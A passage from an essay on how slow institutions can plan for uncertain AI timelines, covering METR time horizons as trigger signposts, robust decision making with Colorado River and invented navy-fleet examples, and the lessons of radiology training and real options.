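Planners can also turn the date into a trigger level on the tide gauge. If water levels rise at *r* millimetres a year and the lead time is *L* years, the trigger must be *r* × *L* millimetres below the threshold. At the recent rate of 3.6 millimetres a year, a 30-year lead time needs a margin of about 11 centimetres. The highest scenario averages about 10.5 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2100, which needs about 31 centimetres. Both margins fit easily on the scale. A five-year gap between reviews matters little, because at the recent rate the sea rises by less than two centimetres in that time.

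### METR's time horizon as a signpost

AI's closest equivalent to a tide gauge is the *time horizon* published by METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI system should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system, fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by the time a human expert needs, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

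The horizon has grown very quickly. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, reached 12 hours.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and the tasks. Lee uses six or seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, which lowered its estimate for the period since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The same change raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

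By the spring METR was running out of hard tasks. The 12-hour figure had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its upper limit. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A METR researcher conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was no longer very plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026.

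Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. Lee calculates that paying one programmer to complete a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming someone could be found to do it. METR nevertheless added much longer tasks in November. The full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), ends with "and are getting harder to measure".

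Measurement error in AI time horizons matters little to a slow institution. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A large systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a doubling time of four months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date of any milestone by about five months, which would make little difference to a medical school's plans.

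A bigger problem is that METR measures the horizon on self-contained tasks that a computer can usually score, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. The November update included some work that calls for judgement, and METR's staff did not find any of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of employees.

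Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures for real work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If that gap stayed constant and horizons doubled every four months, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

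Unlike a tide gauge, the time horizon also has uneven units. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### How much warning it would give

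Suppose a medical school with a ten-year lead time had adopted the horizon as its signpost, set its trigger at 12 hours, the level reached in February 2026, and needed to be ready when AI could complete a working year of software development, about 2,000 hours. The 2,000-hour mark is only a stand-in, since nobody has shown that medicine changes at that horizon or any other. The horizon would have to double about 7.4 times, or log₂(2,000 ÷ 12), to get from 12 hours to 2,000. The table shows how much warning the school would have, with a working month of 160 hours for comparison.

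| Doubling time | From 12 hours to a working month | From 12 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 7 months | 26 months | 52 months |

Even on the slowest trend, the school would get less than half the warning it needs. At four months per doubling, the working-year milestone would arrive in the second half of 2028, so the school would have had to decide in 2018 at the latest, before METR's record begins.

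Setting the trigger lower doesn't solve the problem. To get ten years' warning of a horizon *H* that doubles every *d* years, the school would have to act when the horizon reached *H* ÷ 2^(10/*d*). With a seven-month doubling time, that is about 50 seconds, not far above GPT-3.5's horizon. The school would have had to start redesigning medical training at about the time ChatGPT appeared, because a program could do half-minute coding tasks. With a four-month doubling time, the trigger falls to seven thousandths of a second, which is too short to be a meaningful task.

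These figures depend on the trend continuing, and they describe what AI can do, not how widely hospitals use it. The school can't count on hospitals taking another ten years to deploy AI, but if they did, it would have time after all. Its better signposts would then be closer to its own work, such as the share of scans that hospitals let AI report without a doctor.

The school can still use the method if it does some of the ten years' work before any signal appears. Consultation, drafting and approval can all start early, just as the Agency is securing land for barriers it may never build. If the school had completed four years of this work when the trigger was reached, six would remain. That is still longer than any warning in the table, so the school would also need measures it could introduce within a year or two, such as retraining qualified doctors.

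Reviews would have to be far more frequent than on the Thames, because a horizon that doubled every four months would grow more than 30,000-fold between two five-yearly reviews.

### Reviews or automatic responses

A single measure is a poor basis for a plan because it can saturate or mislead. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several, and their 2026 table links each of five areas to a question on which forecasters disagree.

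| Area | What to watch | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests that memorised answers can't pass | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research tasks automated; AI's part in new research directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot schemes | How far economic change lags behind capability |
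| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether larger ones still bring gains | Whether returns to scale are diminishing |
| Sensitive capabilities | Official tests of skills relevant to national security | Whether AI can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them |

The table also records where each indicator stood in early 2026, and some of those entries are already out of date. For example, it lists AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but AI produced a series of mathematical results later that year.

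Sarma and colleagues warn against treating these indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations, exhausted tests meant to last for years and spread rapidly among consumers, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when they are crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They still recommend concrete triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

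Events at Anthropic in November 2026 support the warning. The company's policy had defined in advance a threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold would be met if AI progress ran at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI was plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used the policy and METR's findings to conclude that Anthropic had probably crossed it already.

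Outsiders could not settle the question from the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anyone can check a tide gauge, but a ministry whose trigger depended on this indicator would rely on a private company to tell it when to act.

There is still a good case for binding triggers. The milestones that Sarma and colleagues list may have changed little because no government had committed to act when they were reached. An institution that has promised only to reconsider can always find a reason to wait, especially if acting would be expensive or unpopular. Agreeing on the response beforehand also saves time. If a signal gives 30 months' warning, a two-year inquiry uses up most of it. Students, employers and suppliers can also prepare if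 they know what will happen when an indicator reaches a published value.

A binding trigger has to be hard to set off by accident. If the Thames limit had been 50 closures in any single year, the winter of 2013–14 would have obliged the Agency to start raising walls across London. The limit is an average, so one stormy winter was not treated as a change in the climate. An AI trigger could similarly require two independent measures to agree, or a result to hold for several months, though each safeguard would leave less time to respond.

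How firmly an institution binds itself should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. An examination board could commit to issuing new guidance on AI tools within three months of a trigger, because it could withdraw the guidance the following year. A health service should not cut its intake of trainee doctors automatically, because a mistaken cut is slow to repair. It could instead commit to completing a review by a fixed deadline, with a modest measure, such as a one-year freeze on expansion, taking effect if the review missed that deadline.

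## Weapons stockpiles: testing plans against many futures

The Thames planners can organise their work around one main quantity, the height of the water. An air force buying missiles and bombs has no single measure like this. It doesn't know whom it will fight or when, whether two wars will come close together, or how much money it will have to restock between them. Factories need time to make more weapons, so at the start of a war it has to use whatever it bought years earlier.

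Loeb (2005) found that the process for buying precision-guided munitions at the time predicted demand from a few specific scenarios and did not make cost an integral factor. Planners could not easily see how a cheaper or more expensive stockpile would perform across a range of possible wars. By then, RAND had developed *robust decision making* for such problems. Analysts test plans against a very large number of simulated futures, look for the conditions that make each plan fail, and use what they learn to design a better one.

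None of the simulated futures is a forecast. The idea goes back to a dispute at RAND over combat simulations. In April 1982, as a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands, which Argentina had just invaded, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues who championed the simulations to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces each side would have. The colleagues declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered how insight from an untrustworthy model could be useful. Robust decision making offers one answer, which is that a model that can't predict the next war might still show that a stockpile runs out of long-range missiles whenever two wars fall within three years of each other.

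### The munitions study

*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the question of which mix of weapons to stock for American aircraft when nobody knows what the next two decades of fighting will look like. A missile that can hit a defended target from far away costs much more than a guided bomb, so the same budget buys either a few missiles or many bombs.

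The simulation ran a fast model, which assigned the available weapons to targets, inside a "scenario generator" that produced many thousands of plausible futures. Each future was a twenty-year series of military campaigns. A series is a more demanding test than a single war because winning the first campaign may leave too few weapons for the second.

Lempert and colleagues started with a broad range of weapons mixes, designed potentially more robust ones, and stress-tested them over many futures. They looked closely at how one candidate, "Big+Deter-Mixed", performed in a moderate scenario and in an extreme one. The robust strategy they identified depended on both the air force's target mix and its rules for replacing used weapons after each campaign. A rule that took account of which weapons had run short would gradually correct the original guess about the right mix, instead of restoring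 the same mix after every war.

As a proof of concept, the study shows that analysts can apply the method to a defence budget, but no war has tested the stockpile. For other slow institutions, the finding about replacement rules is probably the most important. A curriculum authority, for example, also chooses a first version and a procedure for revising it, and usually gives far more attention to the first version.

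### The steps, with numbers from the Colorado River

The Colorado River Basin Study gives figures for the whole process. Seven states and the US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages dams in the West, began the study in 2010 and used RAND's method for the analysis. The river supplies water to nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland.

Planners begin by listing the uncertainties outside their control, the actions open to them and the measures of success, and they choose a model that connects all three. On the Colorado, the main uncertainties were future river flows and demand for water. The actions included conservation, desalination and wastewater reuse. One measure of success was whether Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet. Another was whether the upper half of the basin sent an average of at least 7.5 million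 acre-feet a year downstream over each ten-year period. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep.) The Bureau already had a model of the river and its reservoirs, which simulated them month by month from 2012 to 2060.

Next, the analysts test the plans against the futures. The study combined 1,959 sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs are operated, for a total of 23,508 futures. Some of the flows came from historical records or evidence of ancient climates, and others came from climate models.

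The third step is *scenario discovery*, in which an algorithm searches the results for a short description of the futures in which a plan fails. One common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice from the high or low end of one variable, each time choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures. Analysts judge the description by its *coverage*, the share of all failures it includes, and its *density*, the share of the futures it includes that are failures. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 futures, and a description includes 180 futures, of which 150 are failures. The description's coverage is 75% (150 of 200) and its density is about 83% (150 of 180). A longer description might score higher on both, but officials would find it harder to remember and use.

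The states' existing way of managing the Colorado River put the lower half of the basin at risk when the long-run average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought also occurred with an average flow below 13 million. The historical record already contained such conditions. In the warmer climates that the models projected, they could return even with slightly more rain and snow than the historical average.

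This step produces something similar to the thresholds in the Thames plan. Engineers could calculate directly when a wall in London would be too low, but nobody could have worked out the Colorado's combination of average flow and drought from the height of a dam.

Planners then compare the trade-offs. The study tested four packages of projects in futures where the water supply declined. The two that did most to keep Lake Mead from falling critically low cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A third, with more environmental projects, cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well. The fourth contained only the projects that the environmental package shared with one of the first two, which was designed for reliability. This limited both its cost and the protection it could give. The study did not recommend a package, because the choice depended on how much the states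 were willing to pay for a fuller lake.

Finally, planners revise the plans and test them again. The Colorado packages already included triggers. Each simulated year, a manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the previous five years of flow, and started the next project on the list if these were too low. A follow-up analysis tried different trigger values. With triggers that started projects sooner, the packages missed their targets in fewer futures, but their possible costs varied more. In some very dry futures, nothing on the list was enough. The follow-up suggested that the states would probably need more drastic measures, such as new ways of pricing and trading water, if they thought such a future was about 30% likely.

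### An invented example: three fleets

The same reasoning can be done by hand on a small, invented example. A navy is choosing between three fleets of small ships, any of which it could have in service by about 2030. The fixed crewed fleet has ships that are built around their crews and would be hard to convert. The uncrewed fleet relies on AI to run the ships. The mixed modular fleet has both crewed and uncrewed ships, with equipment that the navy can swap.

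The three futures are short, middle and long AI timelines. In the middle one, transformative AI arrives between about 2030 and 2040. A higher score means the fleet defends the country better, and there is no maximum. Each figure in brackets is a regret, the gap between the fleet's score and the best score in that future.

| Fleet | Short | Middle | Long | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed crewed | 20 (80) | 60 (15) | 100 (0) | 80 |
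| Mixed modular | 60 (40) | 75 (0) | 85 (15) | 40 |
| Uncrewed | 100 (0) | 70 (5) | 30 (70) | 70 |

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the *minimax regret* rule, which picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is the mixed fleet, with a largest regret of 40, even though it is not the best plan in either the short future or the long one. The navy would also choose the mixed fleet if it required a score of at least 50 in every future, because no other plan meets that requirement.

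Probabilities can come in at the end. Suppose for a moment that only the short and long futures are possible, and that the short one has probability *p*. The expected scores are:

- fixed crewed fleet: 100 − 80*p*
- mixed modular fleet: 85 − 25*p*
- uncrewed fleet: 30 + 70*p*

The mixed fleet beats the crewed one when *p* is above 15/55, or about 27%, and beats the uncrewed one when *p* is below 55/95, or about 58%. Officials therefore don't have to agree on a probability to choose the mixed fleet, as long as all their estimates fall between 27% and 58%.

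When the middle future is included again, two planners with very different AI timelines might still accept the same fleet. One roughly follows Ord's forecast and gives the short, middle and long futures probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. For this planner, the mixed fleet has an expected score of 77, the crewed fleet 72 and the uncrewed fleet 56. The other planner gives the short future 50% and each of the other two 25%, so the uncrewed fleet scores 75, the mixed fleet 70 and the crewed fleet 50. The second planner would give up five points by accepting the mixed fleet, while the first would give up 21 by accepting the uncrewed fleet.

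This conclusion depends on the scores, which a real navy would have to justify. For example, modular equipment usually costs more. If the extra expense lowered each of the mixed fleet's scores by 15 points, to 45, 60 and 70, no fleet would score at least 50 in every future.

### Is it rational to settle for good enough?

*Robust satisficing* is the rule of choosing the option that is good enough in the widest range of circumstances, which here favours the mixed fleet. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend it as an alternative to maximising expected value, which they think may be self-deceptive when people don't know the odds.

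In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine the rule as RAND's analysts use it. They point out that nobody can yet defend it by its results, because the methods are new and the decisions they inform will take decades to play out, so the case for it has to rest on argument.

One opposing view is that planners should use expected value anyway. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence about climate change doesn't fix precise probabilities but advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values" and maximise expected value. In the two-future version of the fleet example, a navy whose best guess for *p* was 20% would buy the crewed fleet, because its expected score is 84 and the mixed fleet's is 80.

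One reply, which Mogensen and Thorstad identify as the worry behind robust decision making, is that the best plan on one guess may be poor, or even catastrophic, on other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. If the evidence allowed any *p* from 20% to 60%, the crewed fleet could be up to 20 points behind the best choice, and the uncrewed fleet up to 40. The mixed fleet would never be more than four points behind.

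The expected-value objection is harder to answer if flexibility lowers the mixed fleet's scores to 45, 60 and 70. Its largest regret, 55, is still the smallest of any fleet's. But if only the short and long futures are possible, there is no value of *p* at which it has the highest expected score, so someone who trusted any estimate of *p* would buy a different fleet. The navy could justify the mixed fleet only as insurance against its own ignorance, and it would have to ask whether that insurance was worth the lower expected score.

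### Whether the rule relies on hidden probabilities

Critics can also object that the number of futures in which a plan succeeds depends on how an analyst divides them. Suppose the navy returns to the original scores and counts the futures in which each fleet scores at least 70. The mixed and uncrewed fleets each pass in two of the three futures, and the crewed fleet in one. Now suppose an analyst splits the long future into three, with AI arriving in the 2040s, later or never, and gives each of them the long future's scores. The crewed fleet now passes in three of the five futures and the uncrewed fleet in only two, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

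Counting futures in this way treats each one as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad trace the problem to a 1972 measure of robustness, whose inventors acknowledged that it was equivalent to assigning equal probabilities. This is awkward for the method's supporters, who reject the demand for a single set of probabilities.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply, which is that planners can test a plan across a range of probability distributions instead of a range of futures. If the evidence is too thin to support any precise probability, none of those distributions is the correct one, so measuring how many favour a plan does not amount to judging how likely each is to be correct. They doubt this will persuade everyone, partly because writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities unknown, which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails for the more common practice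 of counting futures, since exactly one future will come true.

Planners can limit the damage by not relying on counts. The Colorado analysts used thousands of runs mainly to find the conditions under which plans failed, and then asked how likely those conditions would have to be to change the decision. The range from 27% to 58% in the fleet example similarly makes the probabilities explicit, so officials can dispute them.

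### How the list of plans can change the answer

Regret also depends on which plans are being compared. Suppose someone adds a fourth proposal, a swarm of cheap disposable drones that scores 140 in the short future, 40 in the middle one and 0 in the long one. The swarm's largest regret is 100, so the navy would not choose it. But its high score in the short future raises the mixed fleet's largest regret from 40 to 80, while the uncrewed fleet's stays at 70. Adding the swarm therefore makes the uncrewed fleet the minimax regret choice.

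Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to a spoiler in an election, with each admissible probability as a voter. Under one older rule, each voter supports only the plan with the highest expected score, and the plan with the most votes wins. In the two-future fleet example, if the voters are all the values of *p* from 0% to 100%, the uncrewed fleet wins with 42% of the vote, against 31% for the mixed fleet and 27% for the crewed one. But if the navy listed two nearly identical uncrewed fleets, each slightly better for half of the uncrewed fleet's voters, they would get 21% each and the mixed fleet would win.

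Robust satisficing works more like approval voting, in which people may vote for every candidate they find acceptable. With a standard of 50, every voter approves of the mixed fleet, about 71% approve of the uncrewed fleet and about 63% approve of the crewed fleet. Because the standard is a fixed score, adding the swarm or a duplicate fleet changes none of these figures. Robust decision making usually defines "acceptable" as having a small regret instead, which allows added options to act as spoilers again. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore favour a fixed standard. They add that it suits catastrophes better, since a disaster is just as bad when every alternative would also have led to it.

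The 2003 book by Lempert, Popper and Bankes nonetheless gives a reason for using regret, which is that officials want strategies that "in retrospect, will not appear foolish compared to available alternatives". Regret is also useful in a future where every plan falls below the fixed standard, because the navy would still want to know which plan did least badly. A sensible compromise is to set a fixed minimum for the outcomes that matter most, such as keeping ports open, and use regret only to compare the plans that meet it.

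The result also depends on which futures are on the list. If the navy dropped the long future because it was sure that AI would transform warfare before 2040, the uncrewed fleet's largest regret would fall from 70 to 5, and that fleet would easily beat the mixed one. Minimax regret gives a far-fetched future as much influence as a likely one, so anyone who can add a future to the list may be able to change the result. RAND's analysts often look instead for low regret over a wide range of futures, which makes a single extreme case less important, but someone still has to decide which futures are plausible.

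Another objection is that a planner who only wants a good-enough plan might choose one that does worse than an alternative in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad think planners can easily prevent this by treating "good enough" as a minimum requirement and then ruling out any plan that another one beats in every future.

A more general defence is that the method was meant to inform the choice, not make it. Helgeson, another philosopher, sees these techniques mainly as help with framing a decision, and some of RAND's own writing describes the result as a set of trade-offs for officials to consider. But analysts still have to decide which results to emphasise, and as Mogensen and Thorstad observe, they can't do that without some idea of what a good decision is.

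### Applying the method to AI

So far the method has hardly been used in AI policy. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) recommended it to the US Air Force for long-term investment decisions. Participants in the workshop for that study worried about whether suitable models existed, how faithful they were, and whether the Air Force had the staff for the work. Leftwich and colleagues suggested starting with a mostly qualitative analysis of one timely investment decision, which the Air Force could finish in 8 to 12 months. This analysis wouldn't need sophisticated models of AI and other emerging technologies, which might not exist. There still seems to be no published study that tests AI policies in thousands of simulated futures.

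The AI Futures Project and others already have models that generate many possible dates for AI milestones. But there is no good model of what happens next, such as how a given advance in AI would change the number of radiologists a hospital needs or the value of a crewed ship. The Bureau of Reclamation had a detailed model of its dams and reservoirs, whereas nobody has a comparable model of an economy reorganising itself around AI.

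A rough model can still be useful. In a study from 2000 that Mogensen and Thorstad describe, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidise clean technology as well as tax carbon. They simulated many producers choosing between energy technologies with high, medium and low emissions, under 1,611 combinations of assumptions that represented the plausible futures. They found that a tax with a subsidy could do better than a tax alone if producers had different preferences and if either the technologies became cheaper as more producers used them or producers learned about them by adopting them. This conclusion doesn't require a forecast of how fast clean technology will spread. A study of AI in hospitals or schools could also look for the conditions under which one policy does better than another.

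It would be harder to keep the assumptions realistic, though. Robalino and Lempert kept only futures in which their model reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000, but there is no such record for transformative AI. Even thousands of model runs explore only the futures the model's assumptions allow. Under the AI Futures Project's August model, for example, the pace of progress that METR estimated in November had less than a 4% chance. An analyst who had discarded the least likely 5% of the model's runs could have excluded that future.

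For now, most institutions would have to start with a table like the navy's. A health service could write down three staffing plans and half a dozen futures that differ in how fast hospitals adopt AI, how well it works and how many patients they have. Its officials might never agree on when AI will arrive, but they could argue about whether a plan deserves a score of 20 in one of those futures, and what it would cost to raise that score to 50.

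## Training radiologists: what it is worth to keep a choice open

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". Radiologists are the doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT and MRI scans. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton thought it obvious that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, American hospitals can't find enough radiologists.

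The economist Joshua Gans was in the room and found Hinton's argument compelling at the time. Looking back, Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction that AI would take over diagnosing images was within Hinton's expertise. The advice to stop training radiologists also depended on things outside it, such as what else radiologists do and how hospitals work. It also depended on how hard a mistake would be to repair, and economists have a body of theory about that.

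### A decade of training

An American radiologist spends four years at medical school, a year in general clinical work and four years in radiology, often followed by a year of further specialisation. Students who entered medical school in the autumn of 2016, around the time of Hinton's warning, finished their radiology training in 2025 at the earliest.

Programmes also choose their trainees long before training starts. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Application Process* lists an October 2025 deadline for radiology places that begin in July 2027. Those trainees will qualify in 2031 and could still be working in the 2060s.

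### What happened to radiologists

American medical graduates get their training posts through an annual process called the Match. In 2026 it offered 1,239 places in diagnostic radiology and filled 1,214 of them, or 98%, according to AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site. In 2022 it filled all but one of 1,129. Including interventional radiology, in which doctors use live images to guide procedures, the 2026 total was 1,478. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) reports that this was a record, although the number of applicants had fallen.

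APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, found that the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology was down 15.5% from its 2023 peak. AI may be part of the reason. Ridley's *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?* describes an older survey in which nearly half of more than 150 students were less keen on radiology because of AI. But the number of applicants to all specialties had also fallen by 6% in a year, and interest in radiology has recovered before. In RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change*, a programme director in New York recalls that applications dipped about a decade ago. They later doubled at that director's programme, from 600 to 1,200.

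Qualified radiologists are in great demand. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that their average pay rose 9% in a year to $571,000 in 2025. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Lohr (2025) reports in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400, and that the department had an AI team of 40 people.

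The supply of radiologists has barely kept up with the population. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* describes a Yale study which found that the number of practising radiologists rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, from 11.1 to 11.5 for every 100,000 people after accounting for population growth. Older people need more scans, and their share of the population is growing.

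AI products for radiology became common over the same decade. There were 25 on the American market in 2016 and 253 new approvals in the most recent year, according to Issue Number One, a site run by the City University of New York's journalism school. Hospitals adopted them more slowly, and only about 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025.

### Why demand kept rising

AI began to beat radiologists on some tests well before Hinton's deadline. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most such models detect only one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work.

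They also do worse in unfamiliar hospitals, where the equipment and patients differ. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points. Among models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

Doctors may also read scans less carefully when software is helping them. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists who saw computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group found 68% on the same images without prompts. Many in the first group seem to have taken a missing prompt as a sign that the image was clear. False alarms also create extra work. Curtis Langlotz, a former president of the Radiological Society of North America, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*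 (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to check everything it flags.

Reading images is only part of a radiologist's job. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that it took up 36% of radiologists' time. They spent more time on other work, such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read images. If so, the average share of time spent reading images is probably higher today, and those remote radiologists are more exposed to AI than their colleagues in hospitals.

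American rules on payment and liability also favour human readers. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance schemes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, sets a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor. Makers of such software must show, for example, that it will refuse images that are too blurred to read or of a kind it can't handle. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. Gans thinks the insurers are worried about a real risk, because one faulty program could harm a great many patients.

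Meanwhile, doctors ordered more scans, as they had when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, that change raised radiologists' productivity on CT scans by 98% within a year. Patients also got their results sooner, which made a scan worth ordering in more cases, and the use of imaging among insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists use the term *Jevons paradox* for cases where making a process more efficient increases the total demand for the labour or fuel it uses. Radiologists' caseloads rose by another 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

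AI did not cause most of that growth. The population aged, and emergency doctors ordered scans partly to protect themselves against lawsuits. The shortage therefore shows that AI had not replaced radiologists by 2026, but it is poor evidence that AI creates work for them.

### Radiology AI in late 2026

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that the original statement was too broad and was meant to cover only image analysis. Hinton now thinks it was wrong about the timing but right about the direction, and expects that within a few years most medical images will be interpreted by a radiologist and an AI system working together.

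In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist seeing them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). European screening programmes normally have every mammogram read twice, and Vara estimates that about 97% are normal. The software could therefore remove much of this reading, though nobody yet knows how many of the normal images it will classify as clearly normal. The certificate covers only organised screening, not patients with symptoms, and the company's best-known study tested a different way of using the software.

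Newer products are also broader than the ones Mousa described. In the same month, the FDA cleared software that finds several kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes it as one of the first such products built on a *foundation model*, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The FDA has also granted "breakthrough" status, which speeds up its review but isn't an approval, to Aidoc and Harrison.ai for software that drafts reports. Aidoc's planned product would cover more than 100 findings, according to *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026). Harrison.ai announced its status in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). A week later, *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan* (Hall, 2026) reported that the radiologist Nina Kottler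 had found efficiency gains from generative AI.

Some people are now repeating Hinton's advice. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, believes AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes his view and rejects it. In *The Grouser in the Radiology Reading Room*, Postal (2026) describes a senior radiologist who opposed taking new trainees, arguing that AI would outperform them by the time they qualified. Most people who replied online laughed this off.

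Radiologists have done well over the past decade, but that is weak evidence about the next one. Gans compares them to the canary in a coal mine. Their work looked especially easy to automate, so if they are thriving, people in other jobs can feel safer. But a live canary shows only that the air has been safe so far. Radiologists have mostly faced software that performs one narrow task, and their other duties protected them. A system that could also advise surgeons and supervise scans would remove much of that protection. Governments can also change the rules on payment. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, the economist Christoph Herpfer draws a reassuring lesson from radiology but makes an exception for AGI.

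Hinton's failed forecast shows that in a regulated profession, deployment can come years after a good test result. It does not prove long timelines right for the decade ahead, and nobody can tell from one case how long the next delay will be. A health service still has to decide how many people to train despite that uncertainty.

### Real options and quasi-option value

A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share later at a fixed price. If the share rises above that price, the holder can buy it for less than the market price; otherwise, the holder loses only what the option cost. A *real option* is a similar right over a real investment, such as a factory, a mine or a training programme.

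The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out part of the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A government unsure whether to build in a wild valley can wait and still build later, but once it has built, it can't get the valley back. If the government expects to learn more about what the valley is worth, building now also destroys the chance to use that knowledge. Arrow and Fisher called the value of that chance *quasi-option value*. It counts against building now even if the government doesn't mind taking risks.

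Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their opening example, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has an expected net value of $600, so under the usual rule the firm should build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected net value is $773. It gives up a year of sales but avoids building a factory that would lose money.

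The firm gains by waiting because the factory is hard to sell once built, the news comes soon, and the firm can still build a year later. A training programme that closes for a year may not be able to reopen.

### An invented example: training in two stages

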